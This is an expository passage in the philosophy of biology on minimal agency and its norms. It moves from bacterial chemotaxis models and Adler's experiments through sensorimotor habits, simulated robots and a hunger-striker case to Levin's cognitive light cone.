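The gas fails every test, beginning with individuality, since only the walls of the container hold it together. In passive osmosis, substances cross a cell's membrane only because their concentrations differ on the two sides. This may be just what the cell needs, but the cell's organisation has no influence on the flow. The cell does control the exchange when it pumps ions against their concentration gradient, which is Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's simplest example of agency.

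The kitten needs warmth, so the interaction meets its norm when its mother pulls it closer and warms it. But the mother brings this about, whereas if the kitten crawled towards her, the kitten would be acting. The verdicts in the table therefore apply to particular interactions, and they do not imply that kittens or people with Parkinson's disease are not agents.

The tremor arguably fails the asymmetry condition too, although the table counts the person as the source of the movement. Barandiaran and colleagues write that internal modules do not drive an agent to act, because an agent drives itself as a whole. By this standard, the person may not be the source of a tremor, which arises from faulty brain circuits that the person does not control. The conclusion stays the same, but for both the tremor and the bacterium it is unclear whether "the system" includes everything that happens in the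 body or only what the whole body regulates.

Their full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. A system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an open, autonomous system in E. That is:
   - S is a network in which every process relies on some other process in the network and supports some other one, so that any of them would run down if it were cut off;
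   - E consists of those processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects;
   - S depends on certain conditions, which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively. That is:
   - S alters the constraints that determine how S and E interact;
   - the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The first part supplies individuality and the norm, and the second supplies asymmetry. Agency is relative to a coupling, as the kitten example suggests. "Adaptive" is weaker here than in Di Paolo's 2005 account, because the alteration only has to help maintain the system, and the system doesn't have to detect whether its condition is getting better or worse.

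The first part uses the closure of processes that Nave considers too weak. Taken literally, the 2009 definition seems to make her swingball robot and its ball together an agent, since the robot's adjustments to the wind help keep the rally going. This is one drawback of a definition broad enough to include more than metabolism.

They add in a footnote that a part of the system does not count if it regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the system's current state and organisation. They regard such a part as an external constraint, even if it is physically inside the system, because the system as a whole has no influence on it. They believe that only regulation that emerges from the whole can be sensitive to the norms of the whole. Yet they leave open the status of reflexes, which work independently of much of the body and still help it survive. If the footnote is right, pulling a hand away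 from a hot stove may not be an action. Many people would accept this, but the footnote creates a bigger problem for bacteria.

### Where Moreno, Mossio and Virenque are stricter

Fulda describes Moreno and Mossio's account as having a constitutive dimension, closure of constraints, and an interactive dimension, agency. Virenque and Mossio (2023) develop this account, defining agency as the functions by which a living being governs its relations with its environment. They take the goal of these functions to be the continued existence of the being's organisation. The philosopher Lenny Moss (2024) examines their essay in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency*.

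Virenque and Mossio's account is stricter than the 2009 definition about what can be an agent. Its requirement of closure of constraints rules out the swingball robot. It also rules out a self-sustaining pattern of nerve activity as an agent in its own right, because the pattern alone does not rebuild the nerve cells it runs on. The account is also stricter about what an action has to achieve. In the 2009 definition, an action only has to help maintain some of the system's processes, while for Virenque and Mossio it serves the organisation as a whole. They require adaptivity, the ability to move to a different organisational regime when conditions change, for full autonomy but not for a minimal kind of agency. On adaptivity, they are no stricter than Barandiaran and colleagues, who require every action to be adaptive in their weak sense.

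Treating the whole organisation as the goal of action causes problems in some familiar cases. Fulda notes that neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, chase bacteria much as an amoeba chases its prey, but to protect the body rather than to feed themselves. If the goal is the agent's continued existence, the agent would seem to be the body, even though the neutrophil does the chasing.

Moss has a more basic objection. Virenque and Mossio say that an organism's purpose is to maintain its organisation, and also that an adaptive organism changes its organisation to survive. Moss asks by what mechanism an organisation that maintains itself could also transform itself. Moreno and Mossio answer that adaptive agents preserve an identity more fundamental than their current condition, but Moss thinks they assert this without explaining it.

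Many changes do have a mechanism, though. While *E. coli* grows on glucose, it makes very little of the enzymes that digest lactose. If the glucose runs out and lactose is available, it makes a lot of them. The cell's constraints have changed, but the proteins that control the switch are present before and after. One can therefore say that the cell maintains an organisation that includes the means of changing some of its parts. This does not tell us how much can change before the organisation is a different one. A caterpillar that breaks down much of its body to become a moth is a harder case, and Moss seems right that the word "autonomy" does not settle it.

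Fulda thinks an account of agency should both identify the physical arrangement that makes something an agent and show that explanations in terms of goals add something to causal explanations. He objects that closure of constraints does only the first. If the constraints and their effects fully explain why a cell moved, mentioning its goal adds nothing. In his view, a goal explains behaviour through what the system would have done if the circumstances or the goal had been different. This suggests a test. If the swimming bacterium's goal is food, it should stop approaching a substance it can no longer use as food.

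### A simulated cell that steers by its metabolism

The last row of the table specifies a bacterium whose chemotaxis (movement towards or away from chemicals) depends on its metabolism. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish three relations between metabolism and chemotaxis. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, metabolism builds the sensors and flagella, but moment-to-moment control of swimming depends only on what the sensors detect outside the cell. In metabolism-dependent chemotaxis, the state of the metabolism also influences the pathway between the sensors and the flagella. In metabolism-based chemotaxis, a product of metabolism acts directly on the flagella, without sensors or a separate signalling pathway.

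Egbert and colleagues simulated the metabolism-based kind because no one had modelled it before. Each simulated cell contains one central reaction, in which a catalyst combines a material resource with an energy resource to make more of the catalyst, plus low-energy waste. The catalyst also breaks down over time, so a cell without resources loses it. The cell either runs in a straight line or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction without moving it forward, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is. A hungry cell mostly runs, with occasional turns, until it finds enough to eat. They call this strategy *selective stopping*. *E. coli* instead climbs gradients by responding to whether concentrations are rising or falling.

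The simulations placed 100 cells evenly in a square of 200 by 200 units. In a basic run with one patch of resources, the cells gathered at the patch. Egbert and colleagues then altered the surroundings and compared the results with observations of real bacteria:

- They spread a second, equally usable pair of resources evenly across the square. The cells no longer gathered at the patch, because they were well fed everywhere.
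- They placed two different pairs of resources in two corners and, halfway through, added a chemical that blocked the use of one pair. The cells left that corner and stayed in the other.
- They gave the cells enough food everywhere and then introduced a poison that disrupted the metabolism. The cells moved away from the places where it was most concentrated, although they had no sensor for it.

Researchers had seen all of these patterns in living bacteria. In a further simulation of the mechanism, cells could not use a resource on the right of the square until they had picked up a missing ingredient on the left, and only cells that had done so were attracted to the resource. In another, 5,000 cells over 50 trials faced two resources that increased in different directions and a patch of poison. They gathered where their metabolism ran well under the combined effect rather than where either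 resource was most plentiful.

In all these runs, a substance attracts or repels a cell because of what it does to that cell's metabolism at the time. *Behavioral metabolution*, a later model by the same researchers, extends the idea to evolution. When a cell encounters a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway, the effect on its behaviour works as an immediate evaluation of the new situation. Changes in metabolism can also improve how the cell moves.

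The 2010 model shows that such a mechanism is possible, and Egbert and colleagues claim no more than that. They chose the reaction rates by hand so that the phenomena would appear, and they did not test how far the rates could vary. The simulated cells use no energy to swim and never use up the food around them. The membrane is assumed, so the model reveals little about individuality. Egbert and colleagues also report that the self-reinforcing reaction is not strictly necessary, because a plain reaction that turned food into some product would have produced much of the same behaviour. The results therefore do not show that self-production makes the steering work. The self-reinforcing version still matters for the theory because the substance controlling the cell's movement is also the one the cell has to keep making.

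Selective stopping also falls short of Di Paolo's adaptivity, at least on a strict reading. A cell with little catalyst behaves the same whether its supply is recovering or running out, so it responds to its current condition and not to the direction of change. It still meets the 2009 definition's weaker requirement, since wandering when catalyst is low helps to maintain the cell. Egbert and colleagues report that adding one reactant to the network turned selective stopping into gradient-climbing, so the two strategies may be only a small change apart.

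### Bacteria that swim towards things they cannot use

Since the late 1960s, most biologists have thought that chemotaxis in *E. coli* does not depend on its metabolism. The biochemist Julius Adler published the main evidence in 1969. *E. coli* was not attracted to some chemicals that it metabolises extensively, but was attracted to some that it could not metabolise. Chemicals continued to attract the bacteria when another food was present, unlike in the simulation with food everywhere. Similar molecules competed with each other as attractants, as expected if they shared a sensor. Adler also found mutants that were no longer attracted to certain chemicals but could still metabolise them. He concluded that metabolising an attractant was neither required nor sufficient for chemotaxis.

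By the test based on Fulda's account, the goal of this mechanism is not food, because the bacterium would still approach the chemical if it stopped being usable. This behavior fits the goal of reaching a higher concentration of whatever the sensors detect, which tends to be something useful in the bacterium's usual surroundings.

In some other bacteria, attraction to a chemical depends on metabolism. *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, is not attracted to chemicals that resemble an attractant but cannot be metabolised. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant removes the cells' attraction to that one only, and the presence of another food prevents attraction to all the chemicals tested. Egbert and colleagues cite similar evidence for *Pseudomonas putida* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*. Even in *E. coli*, attraction to oxygen depends on the cell's being able to use it, and there is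 similar evidence for proline and succinate. For glycerol, Adler found no attraction, but a later group found it at similar concentrations.

*E. coli* may have a mechanism like the simulated one. A high concentration of fumarate, an intermediate product of its metabolism, makes its flagella more likely to rotate in the direction that causes tumbling, and fumarate acts directly on the motor without the usual signalling proteins. Egbert and colleagues suggest that this could support metabolism-based chemotaxis in real cells, but nobody had tested the idea when they proposed it.

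So the usual textbook example of minimal agency, *E. coli* swimming towards sugar, is an awkward one. The system that guides the bacterium in Adler's experiments looks very much like a subsystem with a fixed norm. It responds to certain molecules in the same way whether or not the cell can use them, and the rest of the metabolism does not influence it in the short term. If the footnote to the 2009 definition applies, this swimming is not an action of the cell. Since agency is relative to a coupling, the same bacterium could be an agent when it approaches oxygen but not when it approaches a sugar it cannot digest.

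Defenders of the example can appeal to a longer time scale. The cell builds its sensors and flagella, and swimming brings in food that lets it build more of them. Chemotaxis is then part of the cell's closure of constraints, even if metabolism does not steer it from second to second. This reply suits Virenque and Mossio because their account of minimal agency requires the interaction to be a function of a self-maintaining organisation, but not to adjust to the organisation's current needs. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot use it as easily unless they give up or restrict the footnote.

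It would be reasonable to require actions to track the agent's needs only over a longer time scale. A bacterium that swims towards something it cannot use makes a mistake by the standard of its own survival, and having norms means being able to make mistakes. Requiring every action to track the agent's needs would exclude many ordinary errors, like that of a fish that takes a lure. Still, the longer time scale supports a more modest conclusion than the theory was meant to establish. It explains why the chemotaxis system has a purpose for the cell, much as it would explain the purpose of the heart. It does not show that the cell as a whole regulates where it swims, which was supposed to make swimming an action.

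An organism may need to respond both to its surroundings and to its own metabolism. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a minimal model of metabolism to compare cells that respond only to one or the other. In its basic form, each kind of control failed to prolong the cell's survival in certain situations, but a simple switch between them combined them effectively. With such a switch, a subsystem with a fixed norm can steer the cell, while the state of the whole cell determines when it does so. Similarly, a well-fed cat may ignore a movement in the grass that would make a hungry one pounce.

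## From metabolism to habits and foresight

Jonas thought that animals differ from plants in the distance and time between needing something and getting it. A plant's roots take up water and minerals from soil they already touch. An animal needs things that are somewhere else, so it has to perceive them from a distance, move towards them, and keep wanting them until it arrives. A cat hunting a mouse, for example, has to cross the lawn to reach it, using energy now for a meal it may not get.

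Foresight means choosing present actions by representing or predicting their later results. It helps only a creature that has a gap like this to cross, so theorists who ground foresight in metabolism try to explain how the gap widened. They trace the widening from nerves that work partly apart from the body's chemistry, through memory and a sense of distance, to the human use of maps and dates.

### Nerves that work at their own speed

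A bacterium can use the same chemistry to feed itself and to steer, as the simulated cells did when the catalyst they had to keep making also controlled their tumbling. Its small size helps because a small molecule diffuses the two micrometres from one end of *E. coli* to the other in a few thousandths of a second. But diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so the same molecule would need about a day to travel a centimetre.

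Barandiaran (2003), following Moreno and Lasa, argued in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* that the nervous system arose in response to a related problem of speed. The reactions that rebuild a body are slower than the movements it has to control, and the mismatch grows with body size. If the same processes had to do both jobs, few kinds of organism would be possible. Many more are possible when some cells carry fast electrical signals and the rest of the body does the rebuilding.

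Barandiaran calls the resulting relation *hierarchical decoupling*. Metabolism builds and repairs the nerve cells, but it does not determine what they do from moment to moment. The same glucose can power a leap to the left or to the right. Metabolism also depends on the nervous system, since a cat that leaps the wrong way goes hungry. Metabolism ultimately constrains what the nervous system does, but only through the matter and energy that come in, whatever pattern of nerve activity brought them in.

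To model this, Barandiaran borrowed the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's idea of *essential variables*, quantities such as blood sugar or body temperature that must stay within limits for the organism to live. The nervous system can change them only by moving the body, which affects what the animal eats or how warm it gets. The variables in turn produce signals, such as hunger and pain, which the nervous system uses to adjust how it links sensing to moving. Barandiaran ascribes *behavioural adaptive autonomy* to an animal that keeps its essential variables within limits by making these adjustments itself. Like the 2009 definition of agency, this excludes cases where a parent's care keeps the variables within limits.

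Decoupling gives the nervous system freedom in how it meets the body's needs, but in this early version it does not give the animal any needs beyond those of its body. Barandiaran wrote that norms carry over from metabolism to behaviour through the essential variables, so the cat's leap is good or bad according to how it affects variables such as the cat's blood sugar.

### What a bacterium, a bee and a person can find their way by

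In the last part of their 2009 paper, which they present as less rigorous than the rest, Barandiaran and colleagues ask what space and time are for different organisms. A swimming *E. coli* senses only changes in chemical concentration over time, so it makes no difference to the cell that the gradient lies in space. If an experimenter raises the concentration everywhere at once, the bacterium responds as though it were swimming up a gradient.

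A honeybee flying back to the hive has more information to guide it. Barandiaran and colleagues cite a proposal by Cartwright and Collett that the bee remembers a series of views and moves to match them in order. This memory records the order of places, such as a barn after an oak, but not the distances between them. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances and angles. The bee does not fit entirely within the lower stage, because its waggle dance indicates to other bees the direction of food and roughly how far away it is.

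Distances matter for foresight because they let an animal do something it has never done before. An animal that remembers only a sequence can retrace its steps. An animal that keeps track of distance and direction can go 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, and head straight home across 50 metres of ground it has never crossed. Desert ants do this after a winding search for food.

Humans add symbols. We tend to think of space as a uniform three-dimensional box, although our bodies treat up and down very differently from left and right because gravity acts on the sense of balance. We also picture time as a line or an arrow. Barandiaran and colleagues say that each of these additions puts more distance between a stimulus and its meaning for the organism. Sugar touching a bacterium's receptors has an effect within seconds. A diary entry reading "dentist, 3 March" doesn't resemble a toothache,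 but it can prompt someone to go to the dentist when nothing hurts.

Memory does not always have to be inside the animal. Barandiaran and colleagues point to work by Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo on tasks that require a system to tell in what order things happened. A device whose output depends only on its present input cannot do this if it is stationary, but it can if it moves, because its earlier responses have changed where it is and so what it senses now. Its position serves partly as a memory. This weakens the idea that looking further ahead always requires more machinery in the brain.

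The sequence from bacterium to bee to person describes well what organisms can take into account, but it does not explain how they got from one stage to the next. Barandiaran and colleagues consider reconstructing that process one of the hardest tasks ahead. The sequence also concerns only how far an organism can reach for what it needs. If the needs themselves all came from metabolism, human foresight would serve only to keep people fed. But people make ten-year plans to learn the violin, and the theory has to explain where such goals come from.

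### Habits that last only while someone practises them

Barandiaran and others came to favour the view that habits can sustain themselves much as cells do. *Sensorimotor autonomy* is self-sustaining organisation at the level of habits and skills rather than chemistry. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), a paper on simulated robots, defines it as an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that generate its behaviour.

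The basic structure is a habit, or *sensorimotor scheme*. Riding a bicycle, for example, involves pathways in the nervous system and regular relations between moving and sensing, such as the way the feeling of falling stops when the rider steers into the fall. A habit resembles a living cell in two ways. It fades if nobody enacts it, as a membrane decays if the cell stops making new molecules for it. Enacting it also strengthens what supports it. For instance, connections between nerve cells grow stronger when the cells are active together.

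A single habit sets a very poor norm. Whatever leads a smoker to the next cigarette is good for the habit of smoking, and by this standard no habit could be bad, only more or less successful at continuing. The theory therefore treats a network of habits as the individual. According to *Sensorimotor agency*, a chapter on perception and action, an agent's acts make it a distinct agent, and a network of precarious schemes that stabilise one another can meet the conditions of agency.

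An amateur violinist might practise scales, play in a quartet on Thursdays, and avoid sports that could hurt her hands. Practising makes the quartet possible, and the quartet gives her a reason to practise. Protecting her hands preserves both, and would seem pointless without them. These habits form a network in which each depends on and supports others. If she breaks her wrist, the whole network is at risk. Her metabolism may be unharmed, but something has gone wrong by a standard that comes from the network itself. If she then takes up teaching, or joins a choir with the same friends, she is counteracting the breakdown before it is complete, which is adaptivity at the level of habits.

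Goals operate within such a network. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe a goal as a second-order constraint, a constraint on structures that already constrain behaviour. They also describe it as a transient attractor, where an attractor is a state that a system settles towards from many starting points. The violinist's habits already shape how she moves. The goal of getting to rehearsal by seven shapes which of those habits she uses for the next hour, such as cycling or taking the bus, and it stops shaping them when she arrives. Barandiaran and Rama link such goals, as means to further ends, to the self-maintenance of the whole sensorimotor organisation. On this account, the possibility of error depends on how the agent maintains itself now, not on a history of natural selection.

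### Robots with habits and no task

In 2014, Egbert and Barandiaran put a version of this idea into a computer model. A mechanism they named the *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium* controls their simulated robot. The robot's sensor readings and motor settings at any moment mark a point in an abstract space, and as the robot moves, the point traces a path. The medium works a little like long grass that people walk through. Taking a path makes the robot more likely to take a similar one later, and paths it stops using lose their influence.

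Some made-up figures show how a norm could arise here. Suppose a path loses 1 unit of strength a second and gains 10 units with each pass. A robot that circles a lamp every 8 seconds strengthens the path by 2 units a lap. If an obstacle lengthens each lap to 14 seconds, the path loses 4 units a lap, and a path with a strength of 40 units will be gone after ten laps, or 140 seconds. The habit lasts only if the robot passes at least once every 10 seconds, much as the protocell needed 100 food molecules a minute, even though nobody gave the robot the task of circling lamps.

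The later simulations reported in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* used the same kind of medium. Each robot spontaneously formed and re-enacted a set of different habits, which came to affect one another. The habits of robots with vision were more like one another than like the habits of robots with hearing. So the habits were not arbitrary, even though no designer had specified them and no score rewarded them.

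The paper presents this as an alternative to judging minds by how well they solve problems. Almost anything solves a problem if an observer supplies one. A bottle lid, one of the paper's examples, solves the problem of spills. An organism, by contrast, has problems of its own, which it must deal with to persist. On this view, a robot without a living body could also have problems of its own if its behaviour had to sustain itself.

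A study at the University of Auckland used a simple simulated robot to apply the 2009 definition of agency to self-maintaining patterns in this medium. It argued that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that benefit their own viability. These claims cover the definition's requirements of individuality and a norm for the interaction to serve. The remaining question is whether the pattern itself brings about the adaptation, as interactional asymmetry requires. If it doesn't, the pattern merely benefits from the adaptation, like the kitten warmed by its mother.

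The study rightly compares the adaptation with two forms of bacterial chemotaxis, one independent of metabolism and one based on it. If a fixed mechanism does the adapting, that mechanism is an external constraint on the pattern under the footnote to the 2009 definition, like the sugar sensors in Adler's bacteria. If the pattern's own condition does the steering, the case resembles the simulated cell that tumbles more when it has plenty of catalyst. The medium seems closer to the simulated cell, because the habit has to maintain the strength of the paths, and that strength also drives the motors. On that reading, a habit in the model meets all three conditions, at least minimally.

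Nave's objection to the swingball robot still applies. When a habit in the simulation dies out, the robot and the medium remain, ready for another habit, so only the activity is precarious. The programmer also chose how fast paths fade, which sets the threshold the habit has to meet. A defender can reply that a cell does not choose how fast its membrane decays either, because the laws of chemistry set that rate. That is a fair answer about the threshold, but it does not answer Nave's objection, because the habit does not make the robot in the way a cell makes the parts that do its work.

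### Whether an agent has to be alive

Barandiaran and colleagues name two pairs of opponents who restrict autonomy to metabolism or biological organisation: Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, and Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker. Christensen and Hooker define agents as entities that engage in goal-directed interaction under norms. This definition does not mention metabolism, so the restriction has to come from what they accept as a source of norms.

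Everyone in this debate agrees that a living cell regulating its exchanges with its surroundings is an agent, and that an agent has to be an organisation that sustains itself. Moreno even supplied the argument that nervous systems are decoupled from metabolism. The dispute is over what can serve as the self-sustaining organisation. Barandiaran and colleagues accept networks of habits as well as chemistry, so for them life is not necessary for agency, though it is sufficient, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno accept only a system that makes its own material parts.

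Barandiaran and colleagues reach their conclusion without producing an agent that isn't alive, by describing what a living agent does in terms general enough that something else might do it too. They say that the processes of interaction must trace back to an organisation with properties similar to those of metabolism. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno would disagree with them about whether self-production is one of the properties that matter. So it helps to look for a case that the two positions describe differently.

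### The hunger striker

In 1981 the Irish republican prisoner Bobby Sands died on the 66th day of a hunger strike, which he had begun because he wanted the authorities to treat him and his fellow inmates as political prisoners. Refusing food is a clear case of regulating one's exchanges with the environment, and few behaviours seem more deliberate. Yet it works against the metabolism that, on the stricter view, makes the striker an agent.

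If all of a person's norms came from her metabolism, a hunger striker would be failing by refusing food. That is the right standard for her body, which is starving, and for her hunger, which continues even though she has decided to ignore it, but it is the wrong standard for her action. A fish that takes a lure is mistaken about food, whereas the striker knows what food is and what will happen without it, and by her own standard she would fail by eating.

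Someone who ties agency to metabolism could reply that most hunger strikers hope to live. The strike works as a threat only because everyone knows that the striker needs food, so she may be taking a risk for a benefit, like an antelope that crosses a river full of crocodiles to reach better grass. This is true of many strikes, but it doesn't cover a striker who would rather die than give in. Another reply is that metabolism maintains a brain capable of keeping commitments, and that keeping commitments usually helps people survive. That explains how she came to have the ability, but not why eating on the fortieth day would count as a failure when it would help her body more than anything else.

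The 2009 definition does better, if we specify which system it applies to. It requires that a change in the interaction help to maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system. Refusing food maintains none of her metabolic processes for long, so it is not an action of her metabolism. But it does maintain some of her network of habits and commitments, since giving in might end her part in the protest, her standing with the other prisoners, and her sense of herself as someone who keeps her word. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a norm such as loyalty may originate in a society, but they say that the individual still has to take it on, and that success or failure then affects her, for example in her socially constructed identity.

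But if the striker dies, all her habits end too, so the sensorimotor theory cannot explain her fast as a way of preserving her network of habits. Barandiaran and colleagues help by softening their position: the threat an agent responds to need not be a direct danger to its existence and can be a tension or imbalance. The striker faces a conflict between eating and her commitment, and she resolves it by refusing food. This plausibly describes what guides her from day to day, but her norm then has little to do with persisting, which was supposed to be the source of norms. "Some of the processes" is also a very weak requirement, since a person with a gambling compulsion keeps some of her habits going at the expense of the rest.

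So the striker is good evidence against the claim that every norm of a living agent is a norm of its metabolism. But she has a metabolism throughout the strike, so she doesn't show that agents can exist without one. She also doesn't fit a simple version of the rival theory in which a network of habits aims at its own survival.

### Inherited, supported or new

The case bears on whether norms at the level of habits are inherited from metabolism, merely supported by it, or new.

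In 2003 Barandiaran held that behavioural norms are inherited from metabolism through the essential variables. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of decoupling, in which metabolism evaluates only the matter and energy that behaviour brings in. If a violinist plays the same piece twice, once in tune and once a little flat, the two performances use the same energy and bring in no matter or energy. The standard by which one is worse therefore has to come from somewhere other than metabolism. A defender might say that a liking for well-tuned music evolved because it once helped people to cooperate or find mates. That moves the source of the norm to evolutionary history, which the organisational account was meant to do without. A heading in the conclusion of Barandiaran's draft already noted that other sources of norms should be considered.

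The idea that metabolism merely supports the higher norms fits the violinist, whose body supplies energy and working fingers while the standard for her playing comes from music. But it fits hunger, thirst and pain badly, because these guide what an animal looks for or avoids. Some norms of behaviour therefore seem to be inherited from metabolism.

That leaves norms that are new in the sense that the network of habits determines what counts as success. This is the best account of why a broken wrist is a disaster for a violinist and a nuisance for someone else, but the doubt about cells applies here too. The violinist's network of habits may fall apart if she never plays again, but it doesn't follow that this is bad *for the network*. We hardly notice the missing step because she is a living person who minds. The simulated robot involves no such person, so it has only the thin sort of norm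 that the protocell had, a condition for continuing that the pattern can fail to meet.

This suggests a middle position between the two sides. The content of a norm could come from habits or from a society, while its importance to the agent depended on the agent being a living being to whom things matter. That would explain the violinist and the hunger striker without granting that a robot's habits matter to the robot. Nobody has shown that this position is true. It assumes that things matter to living beings in a fuller sense than the organisational account can derive, so the argument returns to Jonas and the evidence of our own experience.

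### People with phones, and people in queues

Every known case of sensorimotor autonomy occurs in a living body, apart from disputed simulations like Egbert and Barandiaran's. This supports Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno less than it may seem to. All animals descend from single cells, and until very recently nothing else on Earth could have formed a habit, so we would see the same pattern whether or not life were necessary. The pattern does put the burden of proof on those who say that life is not necessary, since they have no clear example to point to.

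In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the philosopher Tomczyk (2024) sets wholly artificial systems aside and considers a person using a device, and a group of people. She argues that both can meet the three conditions of the 2009 definition although neither is alive as a whole.

The example of a person with a device comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory of the extended mind. When someone works out a problem with a computer, the person and the program each respond to what the other has just done. If this influence runs continuously both ways, Clark and Chalmers treat the two as one cognitive system. Tomczyk argues that this system separates itself from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and pursues something of value that neither part could have achieved alone. She concedes that the human is responsible for meeting the last two conditions, asymmetry and normativity,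 but thinks this doesn't matter, because the processes that carry out the action are spread across the whole system.

It does seem to matter. By the 2009 definition, the processes in an agent would run down if cut off from one another. If the user closes the laptop and goes for a walk, the joint activity ends, but she and the laptop are both fine. The activity is precarious only in the sense that it stops when she does, like a game of swingball. If the norm belongs to her, she is the agent and the laptop is a tool, however closely the two work together.

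Tomczyk argues in part that boundaries depend on the observer's research interests. She cites Fred Cummins's remark that the mother cat and the kitten could count as one system, in which case the source of the kitten's movement lies inside the agent. But Barandiaran and colleagues introduced the condition of individuality to avoid boundaries that depend on the observer. If an observer can draw the boundary wherever it is useful, an office worker's table and lamp could again count as part of the agent. It would be better to say that several real boundaries can overlap, which the 2009 paper accepts, and that each has to pass the test of mutual dependence.

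Groups pass this test more easily. A choir or a political movement can outlast all its founders, as a cell outlasts its atoms, and its customs die out if the members stop observing them. The systems theorist John Mingers objected that a group does not produce its members, who are produced biologically, can leave when they like, and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory avoids this objection by treating communications, instead of people, as the components of a social system, since communications do give rise to further communications. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explained how communications arise from what individual people do. Tomczyk grants that problems about self-production and boundaries remain unsolved.

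She also uses Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue. No single member could make strangers wait their turn, but the queue as a whole does, through a norm its members uphold together. This shows that a norm can belong to a group, but not that the group is an agent. Most queues do nothing to keep themselves going when the counter closes, and Tomczyk herself finds it hard to ascribe a goal to one. An organised movement is a better candidate for agency, because it recruits, raises money and changes its tactics when it is in danger. The hunger striker's fast might maintain such a movement after her death, though the agent that benefits would then be the movement and not the striker.

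Tomczyk writes in her conclusion that Barandiaran and colleagues tend to recognise only living systems as autonomous agents, though, as she notes earlier in her article, their paper allows for non-living agents in principle. Her examples give their position some support, because if a movement is an agent, an agent need not be an organism. But every movement consists of organisms, whose needs and loyalties supply its energy and its reasons for acting. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno can therefore accept the example and still maintain that there would be no agency without metabolism.

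## Levin's account of goals in cells, tissues and machines

Michael Levin starts from goals, whereas the theorists discussed so far start from an organisation that maintains itself and try to derive goals from it. He uses "goal" much as the cyberneticians did, to mean a state that a system moves towards and returns to when disturbed. He looks for such goals in cells, tissues and computer programs.

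Much of Levin's evidence comes from *basal cognition*, the study of memory, learning and problem-solving in living things without brains. A slime mould, for example, can learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach a reward. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) explains that the mould stores the salt in its body, where it serves as the memory. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) describes the field's task as explaining how many competent small parts come to form an intelligence with larger goals than any of them has.

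Levin thinks that groups of cells solve problems too. He borrows the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach the same goal by different means. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) illustrate it in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* with the kidney tubules of newts. A cross-section of a tubule normally contains 8 to 10 cells around a hollow centre. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, so fewer of them make up a tubule of the same shape. When the cells are very large, a single cell bends round on itself, leaving a hollow in the middle. The same tubule therefore forms by different mechanisms, since a ring of ten cells depends on communication between cells and bending one cell depends on its internal skeleton.

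A frog's face develops in a similar way. If experimenters move a tadpole's eyes and jaws to the wrong places, the organs travel by unusual routes and stop when the face is roughly normal. These cases show Fulda's persistence and plasticity but, as with the guided missile, they don't settle whether the purpose is intrinsic.

### The cognitive light cone

In physics, the light cone of an event is the region of space and time that light from the event can reach, or from which light can reach it. By analogy, an agent's *cognitive light cone* is the region within which it can pursue goals. In 2019 Levin defined its edge as the most distant events in space and time that a system can measure and tries to regulate. His diagrams show time on the vertical axis, with memory below the present and anticipation above it, and all three dimensions of space on the horizontal axis.

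A tick has a very small cone because it remembers little and senses and acts only on what is right next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin doubts that anyone could get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. In Pezzulo and Levin's example, a bacterium's cone covers the local concentration of sugar. A person can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. The second aim will succeed or fail after her death, so her cone extends beyond her own life.

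This account makes the hunger striker less puzzling than theories based on self-maintenance do. If a goal is whatever state a system works towards, that state need not include the system's survival, and Pezzulo and Levin say that people can sacrifice themselves for commitments and values. But the cognitive light cone measures only how large the striker's goal is, not why failing to reach it would be bad for her, which the self-maintenance theories were meant to explain.

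Levin calls the cone semi-quantitative and says it needs much more work. Pezzulo and Levin add that its dimensions in space and time need not grow together, since a honeybee can navigate over long distances without looking far ahead in time.

A more serious problem is that the two ends of the scale seem to involve different abilities. The bacterium responds to sugar it is touching now, while the person needs foresight to represent next century's food prices, which nobody can measure yet. Placing both on one scale assumes that a chemical set point and a represented aim differ only in size. Levin defends this assumption by arguing that every mental capacity evolved gradually from simpler ones.

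### How small goals become large ones

For Levin, the "atom" of cognition is homeostasis, the negative feedback by which a cell keeps some quantity near a set point. Extra chemical steps between sensing and acting delay the response, so the cell's behaviour depends partly on its past. This simple memory lets the cell anticipate as well as react. *E. coli* uses such a delay to compare concentrations as it swims.

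Cells can share what they detect through gap junctions, which are channels that let electrical signals pass directly between neighbouring cells. Cells can open or close these channels. Levin argues that connected cells respond to the same information and therefore regulate conditions across the whole group.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose every cell releases one unit of a signal and divides as long as it detects fewer than 1,000 units. A cell on its own detects one unit, so it keeps dividing whenever it has enough food. If gap junctions spread the signal through a tissue, every cell detects the total, and growth stops at 1,000 cells. If an injury removes 400 cells, the other 600 divide until the tissue is back to 1,000. The tissue now regulates its own size, although each cell still follows the same rule.

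Real tissues restore shape as well as size, and Levin thinks that patterns of voltage across a tissue help store the target. Cells can certainly act as a unit. In an early embryo, cells on the left and right must switch on different genes for the heart and other organs to end up in the correct places. When experimenters disturb this process, the identity each side adopts becomes random, but all the cells on that side still adopt the same one.

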